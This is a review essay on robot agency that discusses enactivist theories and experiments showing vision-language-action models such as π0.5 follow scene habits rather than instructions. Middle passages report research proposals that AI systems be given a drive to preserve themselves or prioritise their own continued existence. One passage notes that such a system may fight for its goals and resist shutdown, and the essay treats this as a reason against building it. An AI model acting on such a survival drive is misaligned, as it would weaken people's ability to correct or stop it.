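Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that an agent must draw its own boundary. If an observer had to draw it, something would have to mark off that observer, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument, but it seems insufficient. A stone ends at its surface even though it didn't build that surface and nobody is looking. So an agent's boundary may have to exist independently of observers, but it doesn't follow that the agent has to make it.

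The robot does worst on normativity. It can fail to get the bowl into the sink, but this is a failure only by the standard of the person who asked. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems optimising an externally fixed function shouldn't serve as models of agency. That rules out π0.5, which learned by reducing its prediction error, and most robots that learned from rewards.

### What a body adds

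A body might matter for agency even if somebody else built it. Miller (2025) argues in *An Eye for an 'I'* that agency requires a sense of embodiment, because an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world it inhabits. She accepts that a program can be an agent within the small world of a game, but thinks its agency is as limited as that world. In her view, high-level agency requires a body in the physical world, where a system can try things out and get better at predicting what its actions will do.

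Miller's condition is much easier to meet than the enactive ones. A robot arm with a camera meets it, and a chatbot that can run code may too, if a game world is enough for low-level agency. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, are similarly permissive, counting a network router as embodied if it senses the traffic passing through it, learns from it and adapts. In this sense, embodiment has little to do with being alive or having limbs.

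The better argument for needing a body concerns feedback. Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which one kitten walked to turn a small carousel while another was carried round and saw much the same things. Only the kitten that moved itself developed normal vision. During training, π0.5 was more like the passenger, since people moved the robot's arms and the network learned from the recordings. Miller describes a program that had learned the video game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to hit a ball. The program struggled when the paddle was slightly higher on the screen, but people adapted almost at once. She suggests this may be easier for people because they are still using the same hands and eyes.

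These cases suggest that acting through a body helps a system learn, but they don't show that a system needs this advantage to be an agent. For example, the kitten that was carried could presumably still go and look for milk.

### Batteries and needs

A body also needs energy, and people have long built machines that maintain their own supply. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter made small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. With a full battery, a tortoise avoided bright light. As the battery ran down, bright light began to attract it, and a lamp marked the hutch where it could recharge. Around the same time, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four connected units, each with a needle meant to stay near the middle of its range. If a needle strayed too far, its unit switched to another setting at random, and the switching continued until the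 needles settled.

Di Paolo later used Ashby's idea in simulated robots that drove towards lights. Their artificial nerve cells changed their connections only when the cells' activity left a certain range. When he swapped the left and right light sensors, the robots at first drove the wrong way. This pushed the cells' activity out of range, so the connections changed, and some robots eventually approached lights again. They recovered this ability by restoring an internal balance, but Di Paolo had chosen the range that defined it.

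In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from whether the standards it uses are its own. A controller with a setpoint evaluates itself, because it keeps measuring how far it is from the target. A reinforcement learner does so more fully, because it can judge an action by its much later effects. In both cases the standard comes from outside the system. Some learners reward themselves for getting better at prediction or control, but Rafiee and Sutton think that even these fall short of norms that arise from the system's own organisation. This is a notable concession because Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

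To see why the standard's source is disputed, suppose engineers reward the kitchen robot for bringing its battery closer to a set level:

$$r=|h^*-h_t|-|h^*-h_{t+1}|$$

Here $h^*$ is the set level, and $h_t$ and $h_{t+1}$ are the charge before and after an action. If the set level is 80% and the robot charges from 30% to 50%, its distance from the set level falls from 50 points to 30, so it earns 50 − 30 = 20. If an engineer changes the set level to 10%, the robot earns rewards for draining its battery toward 10%. The 80% is therefore a designer's target. But the robot needs some charge to do anything, because its motors stop at 0% regardless of what is in the software.

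Enactivists can answer that a flat battery isn't much of a threat, because a recharged robot works as well as it did before, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy falls apart and can't be restarted. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent's own identity must be at risk in what it does, and a robot on a shelf keeps its identity. Wear on its joints is a more serious threat, but the robot can only limit it by moving less. Rafiee and Sutton leave it open whether self-maintenance in a machine should mean looking after its battery, its hardware or its learned competence.

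*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets an even stricter standard. It argues that persisting, or returning to a preferred state, isn't enough for agency, because an observer can find a preferred state in far too many things. The tortoise, the homeostat and a thermostat would all pass that test. The paper instead requires a self-producing organisation that can anticipate and so guide adaptive action.

*Machine Intentions* also describes a blunter objection, the sceptic's intuition that an artefact can't act of its own accord because its design completely determines its purpose. This objection is weak as it stands, because what matters is whether a need is real now, and a need can be real even if somebody deliberately put it there. A sheepdog's hunger is its own, for example, even though people breed sheepdogs for a purpose.

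In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) dispute the claim that only living things have motives of their own. They argue that a bacterium is a rule-following system too, since physical forces and its current state determine everything it does. This refutes the idea that a rule-following system can't have motives. It doesn't answer the enactivists' main point, which is that the bacterium's rules keep it in existence, unlike the rules a robot follows to tidy the kitchen.

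### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers conclude that we should build robots that are at risk. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, start from two conditions of physical life. The agent is part of the world, so the world can damage its sensors, limbs and whatever controls them. The agent also drifts towards terminal states, which no action lets it leave, unless it keeps spending energy. They argue that such an agent will need a drive to stay intact, and that it will do better if it also seeks what they call empowerment, the capacity to influence its own future.

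In a world without chance, one can measure an agent's empowerment as $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of different situations it could bring about within a given time. A working robot that could put the kitchen into any of eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. If it falls down the stairs and breaks, only one state is possible, so its empowerment is 0. A robot that tried to keep its empowerment high would avoid the stairs even if nobody had told it stairs were bad.

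But if engineers programmed the robot to maximise empowerment, they would again be setting the standard from outside. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope instead that vulnerability would produce such behaviour by itself over time, as they think it did in evolution. They also suggest that care for others might follow, because an agent can extend its efforts beyond its own lifetime by helping others survive. It is just as easy to imagine vulnerability leading to conflict, for example between two robots that are low on charge and need the same socket. This is still a proposal, and the simulations are yet to come.

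In a related proposal, Paolo and colleagues suggest that embodied AI should prioritise its own continued existence and its ties to people, and that it would learn the value of truth by doing so. A robot whose survival depended on finding its charger would benefit from an accurate map, but less from accurate beliefs about anything that didn't affect its survival.

*Desire homuncularism* holds that a mind's goals must be made up of what its parts care about. If so, one can't simply add a survival goal to a finished robot. The idea comes from Dennett's late work, which drew on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. In Deacon's simplest case, two physical processes that would each run down alone slow each other's decline, and more complex purposes develop from such pairs. On this view, complex desires about the world must be made from simpler ones. A person's desires meet this condition if her cells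 all keep themselves going in some minimal way, whereas a robot's motors and circuits only resist change passively.

The talk also argues, more practically, that built-up goals are harder to satisfy by deception. Someone could satisfy a company's profit goal by faking one spreadsheet, but they would have to deceive every member of a volunteer club to fake meeting the club's goals. Likewise, a photograph of a bowl in a sink might fool a robot that checks its goal with one camera. But engineers could largely solve that problem by adding a second camera and a weight sensor in the sink, neither of which would need to care about anything. The talk also warns that a system with a real stake in its goals is more likely to fight for them, while an indifferent one is easier to shut down. That is a reason against building robots with such a stake, even if having one would make them agents.

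### Bees, families and habits

Functional accounts of agency mostly avoid requiring a living body. List and Pettit's conditions, for example, concern what a system's states do, regardless of who built the system or whether it can die. The enactive definition also concerns how a system is organised, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, expects that an artificial agent of this kind would function just like a living organism without being biologically alive. Both sides therefore agree that a machine could be an agent, but they disagree about whether it must maintain itself to be one.

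Some animals are awkward for the view that agency requires a living body. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in its skin and tears out of her body. Stinging an intruder looks like a clear case of action, but it hardly maintains the bee. An enactivist could say that the colony is the agent and that stinging maintains the colony. But this has the odd result that the bee acts for herself when she feeds but not when she stings.

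Tomczyk argues that a group, or a person together with a smartphone, can meet all three enactive conditions, because the living members supply the boundary and the norms. She also discusses Fred Cummins's point that if we treat the mother cat and her kittens as one system, the warming comes from inside the system and counts as its action. Enactivists look for agents that exist independently of how anyone describes them, so if the boundaries depend on what an observer wants to study, their account loses some of its advantage over Dennett's. By the same reasoning, a kitchen robot and its owner could together be an agent, though we could not infer from this whether the robot alone is one.

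van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a threshold for agency that mentions neither life nor consciousness. Agents, they say, are systems that things can be up to, as it can be up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table. What an agent does must depend partly on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A single-celled organism fails, because its reactions seem to depend only on what kind of organism it is. The enactivists' clearest example of an agent is therefore not an agent at all on this account. A Mars rover fails too, because people prescribe what it does. π0.5 probably fails as well, since nothing that happens to one robot changes how that robot behaves the next day, unless engineers retrain it.

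Barandiaran and colleagues themselves suggest a way for robots to qualify without a metabolism. A person's norms aren't all about staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains itself through action, so a philosopher struggles to write a good paper partly because being a philosopher is who he is. A robot's habits could in principle sustain themselves in the same way. Those of π0.5 don't, because its weights are fixed, and its tendency to carry bowls to the sink would be just as strong after a year without use. A robot that went on learning might lose the skill if it never used it. If it then looked for bowls to carry because its way of behaving would otherwise break down, it would have a norm that no engineer had written and that didn't depend on its need for power.

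## Experiments that change the instruction or the scene

One way to look for a goal in a robot is to change its instruction or move the objects around it. If "move the bowl to the sink" sets a goal, then "move the cup to the sink" should send the arm to the cup. If somebody moves the bowl before the robot starts, the robot should still reach for the bowl when given the original instruction. But the robot might instead have learned to do the usual job whenever it sees this kitchen, whatever the instruction. Or it might have learned to link the word "bowl" to a movement, so that it reaches to where bowls stood in training.

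| What steers the arm | Told to move the cup, same scene | Told to move the bowl, bowl in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| A goal set by the instruction | Goes to the cup | Goes to the bowl |
| A habit tied to the scene | Goes to the bowl | Goes to the bowl's old place |
| A word tied to a movement | Goes to where cups stood in training | Goes to the bowl's old place |

Moving the bowl can't distinguish the two kinds of shortcut from each other, so an experimenter has to change the request as well.

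Most of the 2026 tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Researchers train a general VLA further on LIBERO's demonstrations and measure how often it succeeds. π0.5 succeeds about 97% of the time, so it appears to follow instructions very well.

### Success without instructions

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on pictures and movements with the instructions masked. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. The gap was also small on three of LIBERO's four suites, for example 90.2% against 97.8% on the Spatial suite. On the fourth, the Goal suite, the model trained without instructions succeeded 9.8% of the time, and the one trained with them 97.4%.

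The Goal suite differs because several tasks start from the same arrangement of objects. A bowl might belong in the drawer or on the stove, and the picture doesn't settle which. Elsewhere the picture gives the task away. Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on what a network can learn from its demonstrations:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The left side is the information that the action $a$ and the instruction $\ell$ share once the picture $v$ is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains given the picture. If every demonstration in one kitchen comes with "move the bowl to the sink", that uncertainty is zero, and the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the picture provides. If four instructions are equally common there, the uncertainty is 2 bits.

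This experiment shows that a robot can do well on such a benchmark without a goal set by words, but not that a robot trained with words ignores them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They took models trained in the normal way and removed the instruction only at test time. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 69.1% of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 on 51.7% and π0 on 18.5%, though all three scored above 94% with instructions. But a robot with no instruction has nothing to disobey, and doing the usual job is a reasonable default, so an instruction that conflicts with the usual job is a better test.

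### New requests in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF for this purpose. Its 50 tasks are feasible in familiar LIBERO scenes, but the models had little or no training on them in those scenes. Some instructions name an object that had only been in the background. π0.5 did best of the three models, completing the new task 13.2% of the time and the scene's old task 60.9% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4% of the time and the old one 78.6%.

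This appears to be a habit tied to the scene, though the words did have some effect. Under new instructions, π0.5's grasps fell around both the requested object and the familiar one. When the researchers removed the familiar object, π0.5's success on one set of new tasks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Evidently it could do many of these tasks, but the familiar object had been diverting the arm.

Models can also learn habits about the order of steps. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated fast-food task in which three models learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink. The researchers then asked for fries followed by a drink. π0.5 had succeeded on 60% and 45% of trials with the trained sequences, but succeeded on only 5% with the new one. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 fell from 75% and 40% to 15%, and Being-H0.5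 fell from 65% and 40% to zero. The models tended to reach for the burger first, as in every demonstration.

In another version, the table started with one burger instead of two, and the models skipped it and went for the fries. In training, a single burger had always meant that the other was already packed. π0.5 behaved similarly on a real arm when told to put all the fruits in a basket. With the mangosteen missing, it packed the lemon and then closed its gripper on the empty spot where the mangosteen should have been, although a robot aiming to clear the table of fruit would have had nothing left to do.

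### Words tied to movements

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* used a coffee-making task to test whether the models understood words for colour and position. The robot had to pick one of two objects, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers paired the words with arrangements of objects in combinations the models had not seen in training, although every object, location and movement was familiar.

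GR00T N1.6 took the right object 100% of the time when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", but only 5% of the time, far below chance, when it said "red" or "blue". If it had ignored the colour words and grasped the same object each time, it would have been right about one colour and wrong about the other. It was almost always wrong about both, which suggests that the words steered it to the wrong object. In training, "red" was paired with a downward movement, and the model apparently learned to move down at the word. The perfect score on position words is therefore weak evidence of understanding, since a robot that moves down at the word "bottom" will be right in any arrangement.

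Being-H0.5 made a different mistake. It mostly took the upper object, which looks like a habit tied to the scene. It was right 100% of the time for "top" and 95% for "red" when the red object was at the top, but only 30% for "bottom" and 45% for "blue". π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% and often stalled. The researchers guess that the word prompted a downward movement and the picture an upward one, and that the two cancelled out.

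In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made both changes listed in the table at the start of this section. They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same, five models went to the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials. The sixth, π0.5, went there in 121 of 200 trials and to the requested object's new position in 42.

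When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, the models behaved in two ways. OpenVLA-OFT and a model called TurboVLA went to the location used in the scene's usual task every time, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 trials, so these three have a habit tied to the scene. π0, its variant π0-FAST and π0.5 instead went to where the requested object had stood in training, in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 trials, though another object now stood there. The instruction affected these last three models by selecting a location from the demonstrations.

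So π0.5 seems to follow the scene in LIBERO-CF but the words here. Part of this conflict may come from how the tests classify the robot's actions. In LIBERO's Object suite, the target is always in one of only two places. If the bowl and the cup shared a place in training, a robot told to fetch the cup could go to the cup's old place and find the bowl there. LIBERO-CF would count this as repeating the old task. Zhang and colleagues chose cases where the places differed, so they could tell whether the robot was following the scene or going to the place it had learned for the named object. LIBERO-CF also includes objects that were absent from the LIBERO demonstrations. The robot had learned no place for those names, so it may well have relied on the scene.

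### Following the wrong object

None of this means that the arm replays a recording. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, ran π0.5 through 381 trials with changed instructions or scenes and classified its behaviour. In 69% of trials it carried out the original task, another task from training or a mixture. In 27% it did at least roughly what the change called for, and in 4% its behaviour became incoherent.

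When the researchers shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm adjusted in 25 of 30 trials. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm usually still went to the original spot. In nine more trials they did both, and every time the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position.

π0.5 adjusts to the shift, so it passes a small version of the sliding-bowl test. The arm keeps to its target through a minor disturbance, which is some evidence that it has a goal in Dung's minimal sense. But the target is whatever stands near the practised spot, even if the instruction names something else. If the robot carried a cup to the sink because the cup stood where the bowl used to be, it would be misleading to say that it wanted the bowl in the sink.

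In a network like π0.5, attention weights set how much one piece of the input contributes to the processing of another. Zhang and colleagues found that when an object is moved, the attention from its name follows it to its new place in π0.5, though not in π0. This suggests that π0.5 does find the moved object in the picture. The researchers then blocked the two routes by which the instruction affects π0.5's movements. One passes through the image, where the name can pick out the matching object. The other runs directly from the words to the part of the network that generates movements.

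By a stricter count than before, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In familiar scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. The instruction therefore steers π0.5 both towards the object it names and towards the place where that object always was in training.

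### Attempts to make robots follow instructions

Some of the proposed fixes strengthen the effect of the words while the robot is working. Fang and colleagues compute one movement from the picture alone, $a_{v}$, and one from the picture and the instruction, $a_{v,\ell}$, and then exaggerate the difference:

$$a=a_{v}+\omega\,(a_{v,\ell}-a_{v})$$

If the arm would move 10 centimetres to the right based on the picture alone, and 6 with the instruction added, then with $\omega=1.5$ it moves 10 + 1.5 × (6 − 10) = 4 centimetres to the right. On LIBERO-CF, this method raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 21.7% when a separately trained network supplied the picture-only movement. On a real arm, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

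The method assumes that the instruction moves the arm in the right direction. If the instruction also moves the arm towards an object's old location, exaggerating the instruction's effect strengthens that error too. Zhang and colleagues tested the version that needs no extra training, using tasks in which objects had been moved. π0.5 reached for a tin of alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, and most of its grasps landed on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

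Their own fix treats the two routes separately. At each small step in generating a movement, it replaces the network's prediction $v$ with

$$\tilde v=v+5\,v_g-v_d$$

where $v_g$ is the part of the prediction that depends on the object's name reaching the image, and $v_d$ is the part that depends on the direct route. On LIBERO tasks with moved objects from the Object suite, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. With the milk, the unaltered π0.5 never reached the object in 50 trials, and the corrected one reached it in 46. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction needs no new training, but it only helps when the network can match the name to the object. It did nothing for the barbecue sauce, because attention from that name hardly favoured the right bottle.

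Other fixes change the training. Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, adds a term to the training objective that favours movements that carry information about the instruction beyond what the picture provides. It raised success on the 24 RoboCasa tasks from 47.8% to 52.6%, and on a test where a real arm had to pick up a vegetable from 71 of 120 trials to 97. Lian and colleagues think the more fundamental remedy is to collect demonstrations in ambiguous scenes, where the right action can't be determined without the instruction.

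Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, tested how well that remedy works. They trained nine models on 75 simulated tasks that share only six starting scenes. Seeing the scene leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO. They scored whether the robot tried to do the right thing separately from whether it succeeded. π0.5 came to depend on the words. Its average score for trying to do the right thing was 55.7% with normal instructions and 12.3% with empty ones.

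Yet π0.5 had mostly learned which instruction goes with which trained task. On tasks with instructions like "to the left of", it scored 99.1% with the objects arranged as in training and 45.5% after the researchers swapped their positions. π0's score fell from 98.2% to zero. On tasks involving colour, size and shape, π0.5 scored 100% with familiar instructions and 32.4% when the instructions combined familiar words in new ways. Guo and colleagues also tried LangForce on these tasks. It left the score after swaps at 6.3%, and the score for new combinations fell from 31.1% to 18.6%.

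A network trained on ambiguous scenes can learn that one picture may call for different movements, yet still learn a fixed movement for each instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore trained π0.5 on pairs of demonstrations with the same instruction but different scenes, where the arm had to move differently. In real-robot tests, they compared training on 400 demonstrations from a single arrangement of objects with training on 400 spread over four arrangements. With objects in positions new to both versions, the single-arrangement version succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the four-arrangement version in 30. The latter figure rose to 35 when they also processed the two demonstrations in each pair together during training.

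This fix produced the largest improvement, but only for changes of destination. In simulation, the training varied where the bowl had to go but never which object to pick up. When the researchers named a new destination, the robot completed the old placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. When they named a different object, it still picked up the bowl. The network seems to have learned the distinctions its training required rather than how to follow instructions in general.

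### Skill, sight and motivation

A robot that fails a new request may be steered by habit, but it may also lack the skill. In LIBERO-CF, π0.5 touched the requested object 30.8% of the time but finished the task only 13.2% of the time, so lack of skill probably explains some of the failures. It can't explain all of them, because the coffee task used only practised movements, and RoboFollow's scores for trying the right thing fell even though its tasks needed no new kind of action. The correction for moved objects also more than doubled success without teaching π0.5 anything, so π0.5 must already have had the skill.

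Poor recognition is harder to rule out. Guo and colleagues tested the vision-language part of π0.5 after it had been trained on their tasks, and it correctly answered 3 of 20 questions about the objects, colours and positions in a scene. A robot that can't tell which block is red may fail to fetch the red one whatever its goal is. However, recognising the objects was not enough for a robot built on another vision-language model. That model answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly, but the robot still scored only 6.3% for trying the right thing after the objects changed places.

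The benchmarks are narrow and sometimes faulty. Nearly all the trials took place on simulated tabletops with a handful of objects. Chen and colleagues found that the released code of LIBERO-PRO, a widely used set of modified LIBERO tasks, gave the robot the old instruction but scored its performance on the new one, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. After they corrected this, π0.5 scored 11% on new requests in the Object suite. A simple program that read the request and had the position of every object scored 90%, so the tasks were feasible.

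The results also hold only for the models tested, most of which had just been trained further on a small set of demonstrations. Such training may itself produce the shortcuts. None of these studies tested π0.7, which Ai and colleagues report follows instructions better after training on more varied data. The real-world evidence against π0.5 is thinner than the simulated evidence. In RoboFollow's trial on a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with trained instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones, but the two sets had different mixes of picking-up and stacking tasks.

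A robot under habitual control could pass all these tests, so passing them would still leave a question about motivation. These studies changed the instructions and the positions of objects, but none changed whether the result was still worth having, as the drain cleaner test would.

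## Experiments that intervene inside the robot's network

If a robot told to move the cup takes the bowl instead, its network may have failed to encode the word "cup", or it may have encoded the word but based the action on the visual scene anyway. The robot's behavior is the same in either case, so to find out which happened, researchers read the activity inside the network, copy it from one run into another, or push it in a chosen direction and watch how the arm moves.

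### Probing, patching and steering

To build a linear probe for the bowl's position, an experimenter runs the network on many recorded scenes and saves its activity at one layer. She then finds the weighted sum of this activity that best predicts where the bowl was, and tests it on scenes she held back. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted probes like this to four VLAs. The probes recovered the gripper's position well in every model but were less accurate about the robot's next movement. Some of the success with the gripper's position is unsurprising, since models like π0.5 receive the robot's joint positions as input. A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information it recovers.

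Activation patching tests whether the robot's network uses particular internal activity to produce its behaviour. It needs two runs that differ in a controlled way, such as one with the instruction "move the bowl to the sink" and one with "move the cup to the sink" in the same kitchen. The experimenter saves the activity from the bowl run, starts the cup run, and overwrites the activity at one chosen layer with the saved version. The rest of the network computes as usual. If the arm now reaches for the bowl, the copied activity affects which object the robot takes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends copying unrelated activity as a control, and checking that deleting the activity destroys the behaviour.

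Steering adds something to the activity instead of replacing it. Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe to work out the smallest push that will do the job. If the probe has weights $w$ and its current estimate of some feature is $\hat\xi$, the smallest change that brings the estimate to a target $\xi^*$ is

$$u=(\xi^*-\hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, the probe's weights were 3 and 4, and the probe estimated that the robot would lift the bowl 0.05 metres when the target was 0.20. The push would be 0.15 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.018, 0.024). This raises the estimate by 3 × 0.018 + 4 × 0.024 = 0.15, which brings it to the target. Researchers would still have to run a trial to find out whether the arm then lifts the bowl higher.

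### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single moments to whole episodes. They recorded a VLA's activity while the robot succeeded at task A. Then they gave the robot a different scene and the instruction for task B, and at every time step overwrote part of the VLA's activity with the recording. In π0.5, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. The rest of the network still received the images and instruction for task B.

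| Model | Episodes | Followed task A's path | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0% |

An episode counts as following task A if the arm's movements match task A's directions more closely than task B's. For most of the models, the percentages exclude near ties. With near ties included, π0.5 stays at 99.6%, but OpenVLA-OFT falls to 77.9% and X-VLA to 39.5%. GR00T N1.5 falls to 6.7% on a measure based on the gripper's velocity. The direction measure is also easy to satisfy. When the researchers shuffled the order of task A's recorded steps in π0.5, between 38 and 45 of 54 episodes still counted as following task A.

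Grant and colleagues think SmolVLA is less affected by the intervention because its action expert repeatedly draws information from the vision-language part. But in SmolVLA they could overwrite only part of what each layer passes on, so the weaker intervention may explain some of the difference.

They call what they injected a "coordinate-bound motor program", meaning a movement tied to fixed places in the workspace and not to the bowl or the cup. To test this on a real arm, they trained π0.5 further on seven tabletop tasks, including putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When the instruction was about the toy but they injected activity recorded during stacking, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they did the reverse, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other 8 it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, it never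 did the wrong task. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had stood during the recording, and the gripper went to the old position in all 50 trials.

This looks like strong evidence of habit, but the method nearly guarantees the result. Overwriting the expert's last layers at every step leaves the current scene no way to influence the movement. Grant and colleagues give the formula for what comes out:

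$$x_{\text{final}}=a_{A}+(\epsilon_{B}-\epsilon_{A})$$

Here $a_A$ is the action from the recording, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ are the random noise the expert started from in each run. Suppose that in the recording one wrist joint started from noise of −0.4 and ended at 0.6, so the network added 1.0. During the replay it adds the same 1.0. If the replay also starts from −0.4, the joint ends at exactly 0.6, whatever the cameras show. The simulated runs started from fresh noise, which added an error, but the real-arm runs reused the recorded noise, so the real arm was playing back recorded commands. If someone recorded the nerve signals to a person's arm and played them back a day later, her hand would also go to where the cup used to be, but this would be no evidence about whether she had wanted the cup.

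The trials without injected activity are more informative. In those trials, the same arm followed the ordinary instruction and reached the object in its new position, so in this test the trained robot was not limited to the old coordinates. The injection does show that the expert's last layers hold a particular movement, and no longer a goal that the robot could reach in some other way.

A partial injection gives the scene some influence. When Grant and colleagues mixed recorded and live activity in equal parts, π0.5 followed task A in 34 of 35 episodes. When recorded activity made up a quarter of the mix, π0.5 followed task A in 4 of 35, though its success on task B fell from 34 episodes to 19.

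### Which object, and where it is

Activity copied from earlier in the network carries different information. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports patching experiments on π0.5 and two other open models, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, with 13 pairs of household objects. In one comparison, the current scene has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The copied activity was recorded with the objects swapped and the instruction to pick up the banana, so the target is on the left in both runs. The arm should still go left if the copied activity specifies a place, but go right, where the banana is now, if it specifies an object.

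When the researchers copied early activity at the word "banana", the arm went right, where the banana was. The copied activity carried no location, so the network used the current picture to find the banana. By contrast, when the instruction was the same but the layout differed, copying activity from deeper layers sent the arm to where the target had been in the recording. Copying it made little difference when the target's position was the same in both runs.

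The study scores each copy by how far it moves the arm's path towards the path for the other object. If the two paths end 40 centimetres apart and a copy shifts the path by 28 centimetres, the score is 0.7. In π0.5, copying what the action expert reads from only three neighbouring layers scored above 0.7. On a real robot, a version whose expert read only layers 14 to 16 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the version that reads all 18 layers.

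These results explain why Grant and colleagues' injections seemed tied to coordinates. The injections copied activity from the end of the process, after the network had turned "banana" into a place and the place into a movement. The patching in *Causal Analysis* covers only the first moment of each episode and only two possible locations.

Grant and colleagues also ran an experiment on the early part of the network, and we learn more about motivation from it than from their replays. They used scenes where several tasks were possible and replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the real instruction. They then calculated the average difference that the real instruction makes to the network's activity, and added it at a single early layer while keeping the filler in place. π0.5 then completed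 the task in 113 of 150 episodes. Adding a random change of the same size gave 6 successes, and adding the difference for another task gave 2. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part.

This is probably the clearest candidate for a motivational state found so far inside a VLA. A small difference in activity determines which task the robot does, and the rest of the network computes the movements. The state comes close to passing List's test of causal control, since the robot usually did the task with the push and rarely without it. But the researchers calculated the push from successful runs in the same scene, and they didn't test whether it could override a conflicting instruction.

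### Instructions that the scene outweighs

When the instruction was removed and not replaced, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of trials on LIBERO's Object suite and 5.8% on its Goal suite, down from over 90% on both. Success again fell more on the Goal suite, because its scenes often allow more than one task. The effect varied widely between models. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 96% of trials without an instruction, while SmolVLA failed all 500. But a version of SmolVLA trained on MetaWorld, another simulated benchmark, completed 82% of the easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do the task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

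Information about the instruction does reach the network's later layers, where a linear probe could distinguish the kinds of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models encode the instruction but use it only when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. The claim that the models encode the instruction is easy to accept but not very informative, because the words are in the input and the probe only had to sort prompts into groups such as correct, empty and negated.

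When they copied the vision-language part's activity from a run with the instruction into a run without it, π0.5's success on the Goal suite rose from 6% to 80%. This part of the network processes words and images together, so the copied activity probably included the instruction. The result, which they present as evidence for the power of vision, could therefore support the opposite view.

Two smaller experiments show that a network may not use information a probe can read. Grant and colleagues found the 20 dimensions of activity, out of 1,024, that best distinguished four tasks in π0.5's action expert, and replaced their values with those from a different task. On three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its original task every time. *STAGE* (2026) describes a preliminary check on OpenVLA, where a probe could read which object was the target. Copying activity from a run with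 a different target moved the robot's command towards that target in only 37 of 100 examples.

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for subtler effects of language. They took 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's long tasks and altered the instructions. Some versions used synonyms or more general words, such as "fruit" for "apple". Others reversed a direction, named an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, or left the instruction out. They then estimated how much each layer of the action expert contributed to the change in the predicted movement. In both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, removing the instruction or reversing a direction had a large effect, while naming an absent object had little effect. π0.5 seemed slightly more sensitive to verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to nouns.

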